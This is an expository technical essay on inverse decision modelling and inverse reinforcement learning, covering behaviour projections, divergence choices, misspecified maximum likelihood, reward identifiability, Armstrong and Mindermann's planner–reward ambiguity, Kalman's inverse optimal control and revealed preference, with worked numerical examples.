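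The driver takes the long road on 82% of mornings. One investigator might assume that her reward is minus the travel time and infer that the probability $q$ she gives to roadworks is 0.4. Another might assume that she believes both roads are open and infer that the view is worth 8 minutes to her, which gives exactly the same fitted behaviour.

Definition 4 joins the two mappings. As the descriptive parameters range over all their allowed values, the planner generates a set of behaviours, $\Phi_{\theta_{\text{norm}}}$. The *behaviour projection* onto this set is the inverse planner followed by the planner:

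$$\text{proj}=F_{\theta_{\text{norm}}}\circ G_{\theta_{\text{norm}}}$$

In Definition 5, an *inverse decision model* is the result of applying this projection to the observed behaviour. The model is therefore itself a behaviour, a distribution over trajectories, and the parameters generate it.

For the investigator who infers $q$, the set contains every driver who takes the long road on between 7.6% ($q=0$) and 99.9% ($q=1$) of mornings. A driver who takes it on 2% of mornings is outside the set. The best fit for this driver sets $q$ to 0 and predicts 7.6%, which leaves a *residual*, or remaining divergence, of 0.031.

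### Earlier methods as planners and inverse planners

The methods in the previous section differ in their planners, in what they fix and in how they score a fit.

| Method | Planner | Fixed in advance | Inferred | Aim of the inverse planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's | Always takes a best action | Transition probabilities, cap on rewards | Reward | Widest margin over other policies |
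| Rust's bus-engine model | Best action, given influences hidden from the analyst | Discount factor, shape of the cost curve | Replacement and running costs | Highest likelihood |
| Maximum causal entropy | Soft-optimal | Features, temperature | Weight on each feature | Matching average features |
| Reddy and colleagues' | Soft-optimal, given possibly false beliefs | Reward for each task | Believed transition probabilities | High likelihood, with a penalty for inconsistent values |
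| Jacob and colleagues' | Stops after a limited number of steps | Planning algorithm | Reward and budgets | Highest likelihood, averaged over budgets |
| Behavioural cloning | Any rule from states to actions | Form of the rule | The rule's own parameters | Highest likelihood |
| Generative adversarial imitation | Any rule from states to actions | Form of the rule | The rule's own parameters | Closest occupancy, with a bonus for entropy |

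In the slides *Quantitative Epistemology*, van der Schaar applies the same scheme to her group's work. For example, to assess how timely a doctor's decisions are, the investigator fixes the deadline and the cost of each test and infers how much weight the doctor puts on accuracy, speed and efficiency.

The idea of studying the two steps as a single mapping is older than the 2021 framework. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked what policy results when a researcher infers a reward from an expert and then trains a new agent on that reward. They worked with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and let the cost of each state–action pair take any value, subject to a penalty $\psi$ on the costs as a whole (a different $\psi$ from the setting above). The combined procedure returns

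$$\text{RL}\circ\text{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)=\arg\min_\pi\;-H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $H$ is causal entropy and $\rho$ is the occupancy measure. The function $\psi^*$, the *convex conjugate* of the penalty on costs, measures how far a policy's occupancy is from the expert's. Inferring a reward and then optimising it therefore amounts to looking for a policy whose occupancy is close to the expert's.

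If the penalty is constant, so that no cost is preferred in advance, the new agent's occupancy matches the expert's exactly. The costs act as Lagrange multipliers, one for each state–action pair, and adjust until the occupancies match for every pair. The new agent therefore reproduces the expert's whole policy. Maximum causal entropy works the same way but matches only a short list of features.

In practice, Ho and Ermon replaced exact matching with a penalty that tolerates some mismatch. A finite set of recordings leaves out most state–action pairs in a large environment, and an exact match would prevent the new agent from ever visiting those pairs.

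In Jarrett and colleagues' restatement of the theorem, a soft-optimal planner with a penalised reward produces the same projection as an unrestricted policy, such as a neural network, fitted by matching distributions. The first method yields a reward function and the second yields network weights, but the fitted behaviour is identical. A good fit is therefore no reason to prefer the description in terms of rewards.

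### Fitting the fitted behaviour again

A projection should be *idempotent*, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing. Suppose that the inverse planner minimises a divergence $D(\phi\,\|\,F(\theta))$, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, that is never negative and is zero only when the behaviours $\phi$ and $F(\theta)$ are equal.

Suppose the inverse planner is given a behaviour that the planner itself generated, $\phi=F(\theta_0)$. The parameters $\theta_0$ achieve a divergence of zero, the lowest possible, so any parameters $\theta_1$ that the inverse planner returns must also achieve zero, and $F(\theta_1)=\phi$. The projection therefore leaves $\phi$ unchanged. Every fitted behaviour is generated by the planner, so fitting it again does not change it.

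The argument doesn't show that $\theta_1=\theta_0$. If we infer both the value of the view and the belief about roadworks, fitting the model to data from a driver who likes the river view may give the parameters of a driver who suspects roadworks, which reproduce the behaviour but explain it wrongly.

Definition 3 is too loose for this argument. Any mapping from behaviour to parameters qualifies as an inverse planner, even one that returns the same parameters for every agent. Jarrett and colleagues note that the inverse planner can "often" be written as a minimisation, but the definition does not require this.

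A prior can break the property. Suppose an agent picks option A in eight of ten choices, and the investigator uses a *maximum a posteriori* fit, which picks the most probable parameter after combining the data with a prior. With a prior density proportional to $p(1-p)$, the fit acts as if the agent had made two extra choices, one of each option, and returns $9/12$, or 75%. If the investigator then fits ten choices from an agent with a 75% rate, using the expected count of 7.5, the fit returns $8.5/12$, or 71%. A third round gives 67%, and the sequence drifts towards 50%. With 1,000 choices at the original 80% rate, the first fit would be 79.9%, so the drift matters mainly in small samples.

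The entropy term in Ho and Ermon's formula has a similar effect, and more data doesn't remove it. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that a suitable penalty turns the formula into a divergence between occupancies minus the entropy of the new policy. If the divergence is $D(\text{fitted}\,\|\,\text{observed})$ and there is a single choice between A and B, the fitted odds are the square root of the observed odds. An agent who picks A 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. The fitted policy has odds of 2 to 1, so it picks A 67% of the time, and a second fit to that policy's behaviour gives 59%. Researchers usually give the entropy term a weight between 0 and 1, and at a weight of 0 the drift disappears.

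Matching occupancy can also break the property, because a driver who alternates between two roads, starting on either with equal chance, can have the same occupancy as one who tosses a coin each morning. If the planner can generate both, the inverse planner may receive the alternating driver and return the coin-tosser. The divergence between their distributions over five-morning trajectories is $4\log2$, or 2.77, because the alternating driver's first choice determines the other four, whereas the coin-tosser's choices are all random. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) proves that the divergence between average state–action distributions is never larger than the divergence between trajectories, so behaviours with similar occupancy can still differ greatly.

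### Missing and multiple nearest behaviours

Some behaviours have no closest match among those the planner can generate. Suppose an agent always picks A. Under a soft-optimal planner, A has probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, which is below 1 for every finite $w$. Raising $w$ always lowers the residual, from 0.0067 at $w = 5$ to 0.00005 at $w = 10$ for example, so no value of $w$ is best. Small samples often produce this problem. An agent who picks A 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of picking it ten times out of ten, and a program searching for the maximum-likelihood $w$ will then raise it until it reaches a limit set by the programmer. Adding perfectly consistent behaviour to the set the planner can generate solves this particular case.

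There can also be more than one nearest behaviour. Suppose two people share a car. One always takes the long road, the other always takes the short one, and each usually keeps the car for two mornings at a time. Over two mornings, the pattern is long–long 49% of the time, short–short 49%, and each mixed pattern 1%. The model has a single driver who takes the long road with probability $p$, independently each morning.

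The set of behaviours this model can generate is curved, so the average of two behaviours in the set can fall outside it. If one driver always takes the long road and another always takes the short road, averaging their behaviour gives the pattern of the shared car, which no value of $p$ can reproduce. Minimising $D(\text{fitted}\,\|\,\text{observed})$ gives two tied best fits, with $p$ at about 98% and about 2%. Minimising $D(\text{observed}\,\|\,\text{fitted})$ gives a single best fit, with $p$ at 50%, which describes neither driver.

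The direction of the divergence also matters for machines. Ke and colleagues consider a driver who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time, and a learner whose steering follows a bell curve of fixed width. Minimising the *forward* divergence, $D(\text{observed}\,\|\,\text{fitted})$, makes the learner cover everything the driver does, so it centres its steering between left and right and often hits the tree. The *reverse* divergence, $D(\text{fitted}\,\|\,\text{observed})$, heavily penalises the learner for doing anything the driver wouldn't do, so the learner settles on left or right, depending on where the search began.

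Ke and colleagues prefer reverse divergence for tasks like this, and they are surely right for a robot that has to get round a tree. But a model that always steers left is a badly wrong account of the driver. In simulated robot control, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that inverse reinforcement learning outperformed behavioural cloning mainly because it matched the states the expert visits, so the direction of the divergence is not the main reason one imitation method performs better than another.

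If the planner can generate the observed behaviour exactly, both directions have their minimum at that behaviour, so the choice between them affects the fitted behaviour only when the model is wrong.

### From likelihood to divergence

Most methods in the table maximise the likelihood of the agent's actions. This is the same as minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole behaviours, even though the likelihood contains no term for the environment.

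Let $o_t$ be the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $h_t$ everything the agent has seen and done up to the moment it acts. The probability of a trajectory is then

$$\phi(o_0,a_0,o_1,\dots)=p(o_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The observed agent and the fitted agent face the same environment, so they share the factors $p(o_0)$ and $p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$. Those factors cancel when we divide one probability by the other. If a driver sees a clear map, takes the long road, meets rain and takes the long road again, the chance of the clear map and of the rain is the same under both behaviours. Only the four road-choice probabilities, two for each behaviour, remain in the ratio. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the observed behaviour gives

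$$D(\phi_{\text{obs}}\,\|\,\phi_{\text{fit}})=\mathbb{E}_{\text{obs}}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi_{\text{obs}}(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{obs}}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi_{\text{fit}}(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the parameters, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second expectation, which is the average log-likelihood of the actions. Ke and colleagues reach the same result for environments where the agent sees the whole state, and identify it with behavioural cloning.

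The cancellation still holds when an agent has false beliefs. A driver's mistaken expectation of roadworks changes her choice, but it doesn't affect whether the barrier is there. The cancellation can fail when the agent has information that is missing from the records. Suppose a mechanic hears a faint rattle that is never recorded, and keeps the engine anyway. His decision is then evidence about the rattle, and the rattle affects what happens next, so the chance of the next observation, given the records, depends on his policy. Rust's assumption that hidden influences are independent from month to month rules this out.

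Reverse divergence is harder to calculate from records because it averages over the fitted agent's trajectories, so the investigator needs to know what the observed agent would do in places it may never have visited. Ke and colleagues describe methods that ask the observed agent directly, and others that estimate the answer by training a classifier to tell the two agents' behaviour apart.

### One rate for two situations

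An agent meets two situations, A and B, equally often. It picks the better action 90% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B. The investigator's model allows only one rate, $p$, for both.

With forward divergence, the investigator minimises the average of $D(0.9\,\|\,p)$ and $D(0.6\,\|\,p)$. This average is smallest when $p$ is the mean of the two rates, 0.75. The divergence is then 0.072 in A and 0.054 in B, so the residual is 0.063 *nats* per choice (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural).

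With the reverse divergence, the fit averages the log-odds instead of the probabilities. The odds of the better action are 9 to 1 in A and 1.5 to 1 in B. The geometric mean of 9 and 1.5 is 3.67, which gives $p=0.786$ and a residual of 0.067.

| Model | Divergence minimised | Rate in A | Rate in B | Residual (nats per choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | – | 50% | 50% | 0.194 (forward) |
| One rate | Forward | 75% | 75% | 0.063 |
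| One rate | Reverse | 78.6% | 78.6% | 0.067 |
| Two rates | Either | 90% | 60% | 0 |

A residual of 0.063 is easy to miss in a short record. After ten choices, the data are typically only 1.9 times as probable under the agent's true rates as under the single-rate model, but after 100 choices they are about 560 times as probable.

A second parameter, which lets the rate differ between A and B, brings the residual to zero but doesn't show why the rates differ. A larger value gap in A, meaning that the agent cares more about getting A right, fits perfectly. So does a higher temperature in B, meaning that the agent cares equally about both but chooses more carelessly in B.

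The investigator doesn't see the residual directly. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains, the log-likelihood estimates the *cross-entropy*, which is the residual plus the entropy of the true behaviour. The single-rate model has a cross-entropy of 0.562 nats per choice. Of this, 0.499 is the agent's own unpredictability, which no model could remove. Separating the two is easy here because each situation recurs many times, but in medical records almost every patient's history is unique, so the investigator can't tell from the likelihood alone how much of the error comes from the model. Later work turns this comparison into a score called completeness.

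### A wrong model with unlimited data

More data would not make the single-rate model fit better. After 10,000 choices, the estimate would be close to 0.75, with a standard error of 0.004, but the residual would still be 0.063.

Statisticians had usually assumed that the true process belonged to the family of models they were fitting. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied the general case where it may not, asking whether the estimate still converges and whether its limit means anything. Robert Berk and Peter Huber had worked on the first question in the 1960s. Under some technical conditions, the estimate converges to the parameter value that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model. Econometricians call this the *pseudo-true* value.

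The core of the argument is short. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood of a model approaches its expected value under the true distribution $g$, which is

$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_g[\log g]-D(g\,\|\,f_\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every $\theta$, so the model with the lowest divergence has the highest likelihood. *MLE under model misspecification* (Stanford lecture notes, 2016) calls the model at this limit the "KL-projection". Jarrett and colleagues apply the same idea to behaviour.

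Those notes assume independent observations and a single best parameter value. An investigator with many separate patients can treat each patient's whole trajectory as one observation. A single long record, such as one driver's commute over ten years, needs further conditions. Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph, explains that it extends the theory to dependent data and also describes how convergence can fail. If several parameter values tie for best, the target is the set of those values. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) develops the theory for this case in models where one parameter value permits several distributions.

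White warned that the limit may not be correct for the quantity an investigator cares about. In the two-situation example, 0.75 is the agent's overall success rate but not its rate in either situation. The limit also depends on the mix of situations. If A made up 80% of encounters, the fitted rate would be 0.84. Under a soft-optimal planner, the inferred ratio of value gap to temperature would rise from 1.10 to 1.66. The investigator would conclude that the agent cared about 50% more, or had become more consistent, when only the mix of situations had changed.

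### What "complete (generative) account" covers

Jarrett and colleagues use the word "complete" for accounts of two different behaviours. They first write that, given a setting and a planner, the parameters give a complete account of the behaviour the planner generates. This is true by construction, since the planner turns the parameters into a full distribution over trajectories. In Definition 5 they write that the fitted behaviour serves as a "complete (generative) account" of the *observed* behaviour, "as its behavior projection". The second claim follows from the first only if the fitted and observed behaviours are the same.

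Definition 5 does not require the projection to be close to the observed behaviour. The single-rate model is an inverse decision model of the two-situation agent, with a residual of 0.063, and so is a planner that can only toss a coin, with a residual of 0.194. The words "as its behavior projection" limit the claim, and on the most charitable reading the account is complete for whatever part of the behaviour the chosen planner can express. But every fit is complete in that sense, including the coin toss, so calling an account "complete" does not distinguish good models from bad ones.

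The term "generative" has more content, because a fitted planner can produce whole courses of behaviour, which a list of average features can't, although the planner needs an environment to do so. An investigator who knows what the agent believed can fit its decisions without an accurate model of the world, because the environment's terms cancel from the likelihood. To generate new trajectories, however, the investigator has to supply a model of the world or run the fitted agent in the real environment. Errors in a supplied model will appear in the generated behaviour, even if every inferred parameter is correct.

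In an appendix, Jarrett and colleagues warn that a projection may "lose too much information" and say that investigators should check that the fitted behaviour is still faithful to the observed behaviour. Their test is to compare the model's accuracy with that of less interpretable alternatives, such as a neural network trained only to imitate. In their medical example, a planner with limited capacity for processing information predicted held-out decisions about as well as the alternatives did. The check is sensible, and I would have put it in the definition, but it compares predictions of the next action given the patient's real history so far, so a model can pass it without ever being run on its own.

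The model is only an "as-if" interpretation, so using it does not imply that anyone plans by solving these equations. Jarrett and colleagues treat the planner and the normative parameters as specifications that the investigator chooses to ask a particular question, not as assumptions about the agent. Such a model can be useful without being a theory of the mind, much as an economist can describe a firm as minimising costs without supposing that anyone there does the calculus.

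An as-if claim can still be false, so the reply doesn't address the residual. The agent that succeeds 90% of the time in A and 60% in B does not behave as if it had the same success rate in both.

An as-if reading is also hard to maintain once the parameters have names like "optimism". In the 2021 paper, clinicians "appear" less optimistic when diagnosing certain groups of patients, but in one of van der Schaar's slides they "are overly pessimistic", and the next step is to ask why. This difference matters for the framework's stated purpose of helping people make better decisions. For example, telling a driver that the short road is open will change her route only if she really suspects roadworks, and a good fit to her past route choices can't show whether she does.

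## Proofs that an exact fit can be uninformative

Some planners can reproduce any agent's behaviour exactly, so an investigator who uses one knows before seeing any data that the residual can be zero. The soft-optimal planner can do this whenever the reward can take any value for each state and action.

### A reward for every policy

A soft-optimal agent's choice probabilities reveal how far the long-run value of each action falls below the value of the state, since $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The long-run value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

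$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$$

For an agent that is soft-optimal, this formula only restates the definitions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the converse. For any function $V$ and any policy that gives every action positive probability, the reward in the formula makes that policy soft-optimal, with $V$ as its value function.

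To see why, add the discounted future value back to the reward. Each action then has a long-run value of $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)$, and the softened maximum over actions is

$$\alpha\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{V(s)}{\alpha}\Big)=V(s)+\alpha\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=V(s)$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. The chosen $V$ therefore solves the soft-optimal equations. Those equations have only one solution, so $V$ is the agent's value function, and the policy that goes with it is $\pi$.

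Suppose an agent picks option A 80% of the time and B 20%. With $\alpha=1$ and $V=0$, the rewards are $\log 0.8=-0.22$ and $\log 0.2=-1.61$. Their exponentials are 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to 1, so the planner returns the observed policy. If A instead leads to a state worth 10, while the current state and the state B leads to are worth 0, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the rewards become −9.22 and −1.61. This agent dislikes A far more than B and picks it for the state it leads to, but its behaviour is the same.

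The formula works just as well for the driver who takes the long road out of habit. At a temperature of 2 and with $V=0$, her reward is −0.4 for the long road and −3.4 for the short one. In the fitted model, she has a preference for the long road worth three minutes, even though she has never compared the two roads.

Setting $V$ to zero makes every state equally valuable, so the agent has no reason to think ahead. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. The freedom to choose $V$ is a known ambiguity called potential shaping, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to very general state and action spaces.

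The result doesn't depend on entropy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the entropy bonus with any smooth, strongly convex function of the policy and reaches the same conclusion about what behaviour can identify, although the recovered reward changes. The argument fails for an *epsilon-greedy* agent, which takes its best action except in a fixed share of cases, when it chooses at random. It takes its inferior actions equally often, so no reward could make it split three options 60–30–10. Its behaviour also reveals less about its reward, because it shows which action is best but not by how much.

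### More parameters than behaviour

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ free values. The policy has only $n(k-1)$ free probabilities, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. Cao and colleagues observe that the $n$ extra values in the reward correspond exactly to the free choice of $V$.

Rust's study of bus engines used 90 mileage bands and two actions, so an unrestricted reward would have 180 values to fit 90 probabilities. Also inferring Zurcher's beliefs about mileage would add 89 free probabilities for each of the 180 combinations of band and action, or 16,020 in all. Rust had estimated the mileage process separately, so with a linear cost curve only two costs were unknown, and the model could easily have fitted badly.

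A *saturated model* is one that can fit every behaviour of a given kind exactly. The soft-optimal planner with an unrestricted reward is saturated for policies that depend on the current state. If an agent's choices also depend on the past, the investigator can include its whole history in the state, and the planner can then fit those choices too. Once the policies match, the fitted and observed distributions over trajectories are identical, because the policy and the environment together determine the distribution.

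A perfect fit from a saturated model is no evidence that the agent plans. The model would fit perfectly whether or not the agent pursues a reward, so the fit doesn't change the odds that it does. Real data can hide this, because finite samples and imperfect optimisation leave some error even in a saturated model, and a small error then looks like evidence for the model. The same problem affects attempts to measure how goal-directed an artificial agent is.

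### From the identity to an estimator

An identity that holds for every agent can still be useful for calculation. Van der Laan and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, start from the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with $V=0$, which they call a "trivial optimum". This reward maximises the likelihood, so they only need to choose among the other rewards that also maximise it.

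The investigator chooses a reward by imposing a *normalisation*, a condition that the reward must meet in every state. The investigator picks a reference policy $\mu$ and a function $g$, and requires the average reward under $\mu$ to equal $g(s)$ in each state $s$. One version sets the reward of a single action, such as doing nothing, to zero. In medicine, an investigator could use records of past outcomes to set the average reward under standard care.

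The first step is classification, which means training any program that predicts the agent's action from the state and taking the logarithm of its probabilities. The second step finds the $Q$ that satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$$

where $a'$ is an action drawn from $\mu$ in the next state. A computer can solve this by repeated regression on recorded transitions. The reward is then $Q(s,a)$ minus its average under $\mu$, plus $g(s)$.

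In the 80–20 example, suppose both options lead to the same next state. If B's reward is set to zero, A's is $\log 0.8-\log 0.2$, or 1.39. If the two rewards must average zero, A's is 0.69 and B's is −0.69. Here the two normalisations give rewards that differ only by a constant, but with several states they can give rewards that lead to different behaviour in a new environment.

The estimator works when its assumptions hold. Van der Laan and colleagues tested it on simulated agents whose true reward satisfied the normalisation. With 40 possible actions, its mean squared error stayed below 0.5, while the error of an earlier method, which relied more on data from one reference action, rose above 4.

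Rawat and Rust also consider agents who don't follow the model. Any policy with positive probabilities has a reward that rationalises it, and the normalisation selects one such reward, but it "need not equal the agent's structural reward", meaning the one that drives its choices. The method would assign the habitual driver a precise reward even though she doesn't choose by maximising one. They add that the normalisation is "far from innocuous", because a false one gives false rewards while the model still fits perfectly.

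Some conclusions don't need the normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that every reward that fits gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. An investigator who is confident that the agent is soft-optimal can therefore use $\log\pi$ to rank policies by the agent's own standards. An investigator without that confidence can conclude only that the ranking reflects how often the agent takes each action.

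### When the planner is unknown too

So far the investigator has known how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an investigator who has to infer this too. They describe a person by a *planner–reward pair* $(p,R)$, where the planner $p$ maps a reward function to a policy. The pair is *compatible* with the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that policies are deterministic, and that the investigator knows the person's policy in every state.

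Their Theorem 1 has two parts. First, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner turns that reward into $\pi$. One such planner returns $\pi$ for every reward. Second, for any planner that can produce $\pi$, some reward makes it do so. This follows from the definition of being able to produce a policy.

Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. More observation can't help, since the observer already knows what the person would do in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a machine that tries to act on the person's behalf. Its *regret* is the reward it loses by not following the best policy. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, for some possible reward its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

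A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann construct four pairs. Three are *degenerate*, meaning that they fit any policy but explain nothing, and the fourth reverses the true explanation.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about a driver who always takes the long road |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed policy, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and follows a fixed rule |
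| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for others | She wants only to do what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for others | She hates what she does and always picks what she hates |
| The true planner, fed the reward with its sign reversed | The true reward with its sign reversed | If she really plans well and loves the river, this pair has her hating the river and planning badly enough to end up beside it |

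The last pair works because the two reversals cancel. If $-p$ is the planner defined by $-p(R)=p(-R)$, then $-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi$.

### Simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a given programming language. Two short instructions can turn the simplest planner-reward pair compatible with the policy into a degenerate pair. The first runs the planner on the reward to produce the policy, and the second turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by adding a reward of zero. If these conversions never add more than $c$ bits, each degenerate pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds at most $c$ bits, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.

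That much is proved, but it depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as the single character "0" and every other pair is extremely long. They call a language *c-reasonable* if the conversions take at most $c$ bits, and leave the question of how small $c$ should be to intuition.

A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. Being within $c$ bits of the simplest pair is therefore a weak result unless $c$ is tiny. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, raised this problem with an earlier draft. The reviewer noted that the number of pairs at least as simple as the degenerate ones could grow exponentially with the constant. The reviewer asked for an upper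 bound but still expected the central claim to hold.

Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim to conclude that a simplicity prior would favour a degenerate pair. They conjecture that any pair people would accept as a reasonable account of someone's wants and biases is considerably more complex than the simplest compatible pair. They describe their three arguments for this conjecture as mostly qualitative.

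The first is that human bias takes a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person has to include how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because in them the person's shortfall from the best policy is either zero everywhere or the same at every step.

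The second argument is that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and even for one person over time. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented people with a well-known puzzle in decision theory, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair would have to encode one set of these judgements, and the policy doesn't determine which one. The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour without finding one.

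These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complex, which few people would deny. But the conjecture compares it with the shortest program for the policy, which is also complex. If people really do have something like a reward and a planner in their heads, the shortest program for their policy might consist of those two things. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain the true pair and would be slightly longer. Physicists face a similar problem, since "the laws are whatever makes these events happen" fits all the data, but they don't conclude that simplicity is useless.

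This reply is weaker against the reversed pair than against the degenerate ones. Engineers minimise cost functions as readily as economists maximise utility functions, so a program that maximises a reward is not obviously shorter than one that minimises the reward's negative. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to attribute one of these rewards to a person rather than the other.

### Modest assumptions

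Armstrong and Mindermann think inferring preferences may still be possible. People do it all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones, combined with data, will be enough.

Assuming that people tend to get more of what they want than of what they don't removes the reversed pair. Excluding the degenerate pairs by name is also easy, but similar pairs remain. For example, requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but an explanation that uses one of them in half of the states and a different one in the rest may still meet the requirement. Measuring complexity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

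Information about how a person decides can help when behaviour alone doesn't show what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game, and she may want either to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. She wants the money if she worked out from the cards that she would probably win, and she wants to please Bob if she judged from his confident manner that she would probably lose. The call is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it differs. Interpreting that calculation still requires assuming that the quantities in Alice's head mean what they appear to mean.

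In practice, nobody fits planners without some restricting assumptions. Jarrett and colleagues ask the investigator to make such assumptions by choosing a planner and fixing the normative parameters. The theorem is a good reason to state these assumptions openly, but it doesn't show that any particular set of them is wrong. Whether a fit is informative depends on how much behaviour the assumptions exclude.

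### Rewards that depend only on the state

The simplest way to make the soft-optimal planner capable of failing to fit some behaviour is to let the reward depend only on the state. The reward then has $n$ values, one per state, but only $n-1$ free parameters, because adding the same constant to every value does not change behaviour. With 10 states and 4 actions, 9 parameters must fit 30 free probabilities, three per state.

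Cao and colleagues give the exact test. If we write out the reward formula for two actions, $a$ and $b$, in the same state, the two rewards must be equal, so

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,b]\Big)$$

A state-only reward is an exact fit to the policy if and only if a single function $V$ satisfies this equation for every state and every pair of actions.

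The agent from the earlier example picks the better action 90% of the time in situation A and 60% in situation B. If the better action leads to a state called "success" in both situations and the other action leads to "failure", the right-hand side is the same in A and B. The odds must then be the same too, so no state-only reward can fit exactly. At best, such a reward matches the single-rate model. An investigator can bring the residual back to zero by treating success in A and success in B as different states, so the strictness of the test depends on which states the investigator chooses to distinguish.

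### Kalman's condition for control rules

Cao and colleagues trace the inverse problem back to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 when a control rule is optimal for some quadratic cost. He considered a system that changes according to $\dot x=Fx+gu$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ is a single control, and a rule $u=-k^\top x$. The cost adds up $x^\top Qx+u^2$ over time, where $Q$ never gives any state a negative cost. Under some technical conditions, the rule is optimal for some such $Q$ if and only if it keeps the system stable and

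$$\big|1+k^\top(i\omega I-F)^{-1}g\big|\ge 1\quad\text{for every real frequency }\omega$$

In engineering terms, the feedback must never amplify a disturbance, whether the disturbance is slow or fast.

Suppose a driver keeps her car in the middle of its lane by steering so that its sideways acceleration is $u=-k_1y-k_2v$, where $y$ is the car's distance from the centre and $v$ is its sideways speed. Kalman's condition then reduces to $k_2^2\ge 2k_1$. With $k_1=1$ and $k_2=2$, she steers as if she minimised $y^2+2v^2+u^2$. With $k_1=1$ and $k_2=1$, the car still returns to the centre after weaving a little, but the weight on $v^2$ would have to be $k_2^2-2k_1=-1$. A negative weight would reward sideways speed, which the model doesn't allow.

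This model has two weights to fit two steering parameters, so counting parameters wouldn't show that it can fail. It can fail because the weights can't be negative and the form of the cost is restricted. If the cost could include products of the state and the control, then $(u+k_1y+k_2v)^2$ would be a valid cost, and the driver's rule would keep it at zero whatever $k_1$ and $k_2$ are. This cost is the quadratic counterpart of the reward $\log\pi$.

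### Revealed preference and random shoppers

Economists have a test that assumes no formula for what people want. Suppose a shopper buys the bundle of goods $x_t$ at prices $p_t$ on day $t$. If $p_t\cdot x_t\ge p_t\cdot x_s$, she could have afforded the bundle $x_s$ that day but bought $x_t$, so she has revealed a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* requires that if a chain of such preferences leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$, $x_t$ was not strictly cheaper than $x_s$ on the day she bought $x_s$.

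Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 what this condition is worth, and Hal Varian later put the result in its modern form. A finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some utility function that increases with every good makes each purchase a best affordable choice. This holds exactly when there are numbers $U_t$ and $\lambda_t>0$ such that

$$U_s\le U_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } t$$

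which a computer can check quickly.

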